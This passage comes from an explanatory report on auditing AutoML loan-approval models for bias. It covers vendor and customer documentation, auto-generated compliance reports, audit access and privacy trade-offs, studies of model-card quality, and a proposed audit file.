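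Some of these records concern the model, including approaches that the developers tried and discarded, but many do not. If the lender's managers settle on the 8% cut-off in a meeting, the minutes may be the only evidence of why. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which nobody hides information but nobody thinks to record it. They also insist on records of what staff actually did, since this often differs from the official procedure. If loan officers regularly overrule the model for customers they know, only a record of each decision will show it.

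### Documenting the platform is not documenting the model

A vendor could publish an excellent FactSheet for its AutoML platform without revealing anything about the lender's model, because the same FactSheet would apply to every customer, including a supermarket that uses the platform to forecast milk sales. The table shows the difference between documenting a platform and documenting a model built with it.

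| Subject | Documentation of the vendor's service | Documentation of the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Kinds of prediction the platform supports | Deciding which loan applicants to approve |
| Missing data | Methods the platform may use to fill blanks | The figure it put in place of missing incomes |
| Search | Algorithms the platform may try | Candidates it trained on this table and their scores |
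| Fairness | Measures the platform can calculate | Approval rates for men and women at the 8% cut-off |
| Changes | New versions of the software | Retrained models and new cut-offs |

An auditor needs both the lender's records and the vendor's documentation. The records might show that the platform trained no simple models, and the documentation might give the reason, which is that the platform skips them for tables above a certain size. Arnold and colleagues anticipated this division of knowledge. When one company builds a service from another's components, Arnold and colleagues want the supplier to produce its own FactSheet, which the company can then include in the FactSheet for the whole service.

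### What automatically generated reports contain

Documentation takes time to write, and several platforms now generate part of it. DataRobot's compliance report is a Word document about a single model. According to DataRobot's *Model Compliance*, the software generates the passages in black, which cover preprocessing, model performance and task-specific details. Passages in blue italics indicate what people still have to write and who should write it. DataRobot presents the report as evidence that a model works as intended and suits its business purpose, and suggests that banks use it to help meet the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk.

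DataRobot's list of what the software writes does not include a comparison between groups. A customer can design its own template and insert other results, so a lender that had measured approval rates by sex could include them, or leave other material out. DataRobot's *Template Builder for compliance reports* explains how to add, edit and delete sections. An auditor who receives such a report should ask for the template too, and for the copy that DataRobot stores with the project, since anyone can edit a Word file.

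The report is not available to every customer. DataRobot's *Compliance* notes that access depends on the customer's configuration, and *Automated Documentation*, an older DataRobot guide for programmers, calls the report a premium add-on. DataRobot also recommends a validation process that goes beyond reading the report, in which a separate team receives it along with any relevant code and data, repeats the development process and runs its own tests.

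Amazon's report for Autopilot is narrower. AWS's *View an Autopilot model performance report* lists its contents as the job and candidate names, the problem type, the metric the search optimised, performance scores and charts, the number of rows tested and the time of the test. The page lists nothing on the model's intended use, the origin of the data or the results for different groups. Autopilot generates these detailed results only for the best model, according to AWS's *View model details*, so the report would not help an auditor look for a fairer candidate.

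An overall table of errors can hide large differences between groups, as one of AWS's examples shows. The model in the example found 353 of 483 positive cases and missed 130. Suppose that 240 of the positive cases were women and 243 were men. If the model missed 65 of each, it found about 73% of both groups. If it missed 100 women and 30 men, it found 58% of the women and 88% of the men. AWS's table would be the same either way.

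H2O's generated report covers rejected models, in a section that *Introduction to H2O AutoDoc* lists as alternative models. The software can produce this section without the training data, but the report then lacks its data overview and its account of how the developer validated the model. According to *Using AutoDoc*, the report may contain the word "unavailable" for a custom model that H2O's commercial software cannot fully inspect. This label is more useful to an auditor than a missing section because it shows what to ask for.

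### Access remedies and vendors' objections

A customer that can export its model and code can give both to an auditor without the vendor's permission. Vendors have a commercial reason to object to exports, because the training procedure is, according to Cen and Alur, arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product. But several vendors already let customers download a finished model's code, which does not reveal the rules of the search. A vendor could also object on security grounds, because someone with a copy of the lender's model could work out which false answers would get a loan approved. The lender can reduce this risk by having the auditor work on the lender's computers. Keeping the model on the vendor's servers would not remove the risk, because attackers can also learn about a model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs, as Arnold and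 colleagues point out.

Keeping the rejected candidates raises objections about cost and privacy. Storage need not cost much, because an auditor can learn a lot from the candidates' predictions alone. If the platform trained 200 candidates for the lender and scored each on the 6,000 validation loans, the resulting 1.2 million predictions would take up about 10 megabytes. An auditor who also knew each borrower's group could use them to compare all 200 candidates at any cut-off. The validation loans include only people the lender approved, so it would be better still to score a few thousand recent applicants with every candidate before deleting any of the models. The auditor would need the models themselves only to test other people later.

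The privacy objection is stronger. Cobbe and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can harm the people they describe if they leak, and that police or surveillance agencies may take an interest in the records. They recommend keeping only what a likely reviewer would need, restricting who can see it and logging each access. The lender could replace names with codes and store borrowers' race and sex in a separate file. Recording everything would also make the important records harder for the auditor to find.

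Some material, such as the source code of the vendor's search software, will never be suitable for export, but an independent auditor could inspect it in confidence. The vendor might fear that the auditor would pass its secrets to a competitor or see other customers' data. Cen and Alur take the first worry seriously, since an auditor with enough access could nearly rebuild the system. The best safeguard is to limit the inspection to a specific question, such as why the search tried no simple models on the lender's table. The auditor could work on the vendor's computers, see only the lender's project and the relevant code, and publish only the conclusion. Everyone else would then have to trust the auditor, so it matters who pays for the audit. Cen and Alur use "external" for auditors hired by the audited company and "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists.

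Notice of changes would reveal much less, since a vendor would only have to announce that a new version of its software may alter predictions or produce different models from the same data. The vendor could object that it updates its software constantly and customers would ignore frequent notices, or that describing a security fix too early would help attackers. Putting a version number on every prediction and publishing a short list of significant changes would avoid most of these problems, and the vendor could delay the details of security fixes.

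A customer has the most power to obtain any of these things before it signs a contract. Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations to make sure at that stage that they can audit a supplier or compel it to provide information. They mention a case in Australia in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and protected it as intellectual property. A contract for the lender's platform could specify:

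- how long the vendor keeps logs and candidate models
- which models, code and predictions the lender may export
- what an auditor may inspect, and under what confidentiality terms
- how much notice the vendor gives of changes or of closing the service
- whether the vendor may release the lender's records to an auditor or a court

Vendors could include audit rights in their standard terms and charge for the auditor's time. This would avoid the expense of negotiating separate terms with thousands of customers, which vendors might raise as an objection. Arnold and colleagues expected customers to demand transparency from AI suppliers, just as retailers pass their own customers' demands on to manufacturers. Lewicki and colleagues are less hopeful, because the vendors are typically large technology companies and their customers may be much smaller and lack technical expertise. A regional lender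 that cannot dictate terms to Google can still choose a platform that already has the features it needs, and in the EU the AI Act's requirement for a written agreement may strengthen its position.

### How complete and accurate published documentation is

Model cards have existed for eight years, and most of the evidence on how developers use them comes from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of the models there have no card and fewer than 15% have a reported accuracy.

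Among models that do have cards, the parts most relevant to a bias audit are often the weakest. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 20% included anything on how to interpret the model. Popular models do better on some points. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 of their cards and found that 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, while 17 included at least one block of code. Dataset documentation follows a similar pattern. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found it most complete on what people can use a dataset for, and least complete on how its creators collected and processed the data.

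Counting completed sections can make documentation look better than it is. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied machine-readable lists of what goes into a model. It warns that a completed field may not contain useful information, and found that many lists lacked information about datasets and limitations. A lender could complete the fairness section with "We take fairness seriously", and a program that checks for empty fields would accept it.

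The information can also be wrong. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the scores developers reported in their cards with those the researchers measured, and tested whether better-documented models performed better. It found only a weak relationship and concluded that documentation alone is not a reliable guide to performance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what others achieved with the same models. In an interview study summarised in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers were also selective about which ethical issues they documented.

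These studies mostly concern models that developers give away, often with no legal duty to document them. A bank that has to satisfy a regulator may document its models better, and software that copies settings from a training job will make fewer mistakes than a person filling in a form. Still, AutoML software cannot write most of the sections that developers tend to neglect, such as those on where the data came from and what could go wrong.

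Even accurate documentation helps only if a reader notices the problem. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites evidence that interactive model cards help people understand how a model behaves, but no study appears to have given people the documentation of a biased AutoML model and counted how many noticed the bias.

### Three studies of trust in AutoML

The closest research is *Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020), which reports three small studies of whether more information makes people trust AutoML. Several of the researchers worked at IBM, and the second study used IBM's AutoAI.

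In the first, four computer science students tried the platforms from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O for 30 minutes each and described their thoughts as they went. All four said they did not understand some of what the software was doing. One said, "I have no idea what was done to the data." Each preferred a different platform.

The second study was an experiment with 20 students who had some knowledge of machine learning. They viewed printed screenshots of an AutoAI project that had produced four models for approving loans. Everyone saw a basic set of screenshots and a set with one addition, in random order. For half the students, the addition was charts showing how the values in each column were distributed, with written explanations, and for the other half it was a diagram of how the software had created new features. The students then rated their trust and understanding from one to five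 and said whether they would deploy any of the models.

| | Basic screenshots | With added information |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Average understanding | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would use one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The charts and the diagram had similar effects, and the study was too small to show whether one worked better.

In the third study, the same people sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by how important that information was for their trust. Measures of the model's performance came first, followed by charts of it and an explanation of how the software had prepared the data. How the software had split the data came 24th, although the insurance experiment described earlier found that the split affected measured fairness more than any other single decision. None of the 27 cards mentioned fairness or a comparison between groups. Participants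 could add their own cards, but only four did.

Drozdal and colleagues show that extra information can make people more willing to use a model, but this does not mean that it helps them judge the model. Both sets of screenshots showed the same four models, so the models had not improved when the number of people willing to use one rose from 3 to 16. If all four had discriminated against women, the added information would have persuaded 13 more people to use a discriminatory model. The participants may have had good reasons to feel more confident, but the study had no right answer to check their judgments against.

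Researchers testing bias detection would need models whose faults they already know. Suppose they showed people a fair model and a biased one, and extra charts raised the share willing to use each model from 15% to 80%. The charts would have increased trust without helping anyone tell the two models apart. Useful documentation would make people more willing to use the fair model and less willing to use the biased one.

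### The criterion audit

If readers cannot be relied on to notice problems in the documents, an auditor can check the documents against a fixed list. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls this a criterion audit and models it on financial auditing. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets each of a set of published criteria from a particular law or standard. Auditors would need standard training and accreditation and would have to publish at least part of the results. All six researchers have ties to BABL AI, a company that sells such audits.

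The auditor could test the model directly, but Lam and colleagues prefer what they call indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence. They argue that this is more efficient and that auditors may not be impartial about the quality of their own tests. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and what the company uses it for.
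2. The company submits documents as evidence that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching the company's staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that states whether the system meets each criterion.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for New York City's bias-audit law. Eight concern the impact ratios, including how the company defined a favourable outcome and which data it used. Three require someone at the company to be responsible for the risk of bias and to have carried out that responsibility. The last three require an assessment of those risks. The law requires only that the ratios be calculated, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't judge a calculation without knowing how the company made its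 choices. In one of their examples, a recruiter's screen lists candidates over several pages, and those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. An auditor who read this in a risk assessment would question a ratio that ignored a candidate's place in the list.

Verification would catch some of the failures described above. A vague sentence about fairness would not satisfy a criterion that requires impact ratios for every group, and repeating the calculation would probably expose a made-up ratio. A weakness of indirect verification is that the company decides which tests to run and has an interest in passing. Like the law itself, the main criteria for New York set no minimum ratio, and they do not require a comparison with other models. The lender could meet them all without anyone learning that candidate D existed. A criterion for AutoML models could address this by requiring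 the customer to report the approval rates of, say, its ten most accurate candidates and to explain its choice.

### An audit file for the loan model

The lender could assemble most of what an auditor would need, provided it started before uploading the loan table. The file below combines parts of the proposals described above.

| Item | Who holds it | When to save it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
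| Contract and audit terms | Lender and vendor | Before buying | What may an auditor see? |
| Purpose of the model and definition of default | Lender | Before uploading the table | What does the model predict, and why? |
| Original loan table and its datasheet | Lender | Before uploading the table | Who is missing, and whose incomes are blank? |
| Applicants' groups, where the law allows, in a separate file | Lender | When people apply | Can anyone measure a gap? |
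| Target, metric, excluded columns and software version | Lender's account on the platform | On the day of training | What did the lender ask the platform to do? |
| Data-preparation code or transformed tables | Platform | As soon as training ends | How did the platform fill in missing incomes? |
| Search log | Platform | Before the vendor deletes it, which may be after 30 days | Which candidates did the platform train? |
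| Every candidate's predictions for the same people | Platform, or the lender if it runs the candidates itself | Before anyone deletes the candidates | Was there a model with a smaller gap? |
| Final model, or its scores for a fixed set of test applications | Platform | At launch and after every change | Is this still the model that the auditor tested? |
| Cut-off and the reasons for it | Lender | Before the first decision and at every change | Would another cut-off have narrowed the gap? |
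| Each application, score, decision and manual override | Lender | At every decision | What happened to real applicants? |
| Vendor's notices of changes | Vendor | On arrival | Could an update have altered the results? |
| All bias tests, including unfavourable ones | Lender or auditor | After each test | What did the lender know, and when? |
| Complaints, appeals and their outcomes | Lender | When each case closes | Did anyone correct the mistakes? |

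Suppose a woman complains of discrimination after the lender turns her down. An auditor could use the saved decisions to calculate the impact ratio for women and check whether loan officers had overruled the model. If she had left the income field blank, the preparation code would show what income the platform had assumed for her. The auditor could also use the candidate models' predictions to look for a model that was about as accurate and approved more women.

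Her lawyers could also use the file against the lender in court, so a lender may not want to save the candidates' predictions unless a law, a regulator or its own policy requires it.
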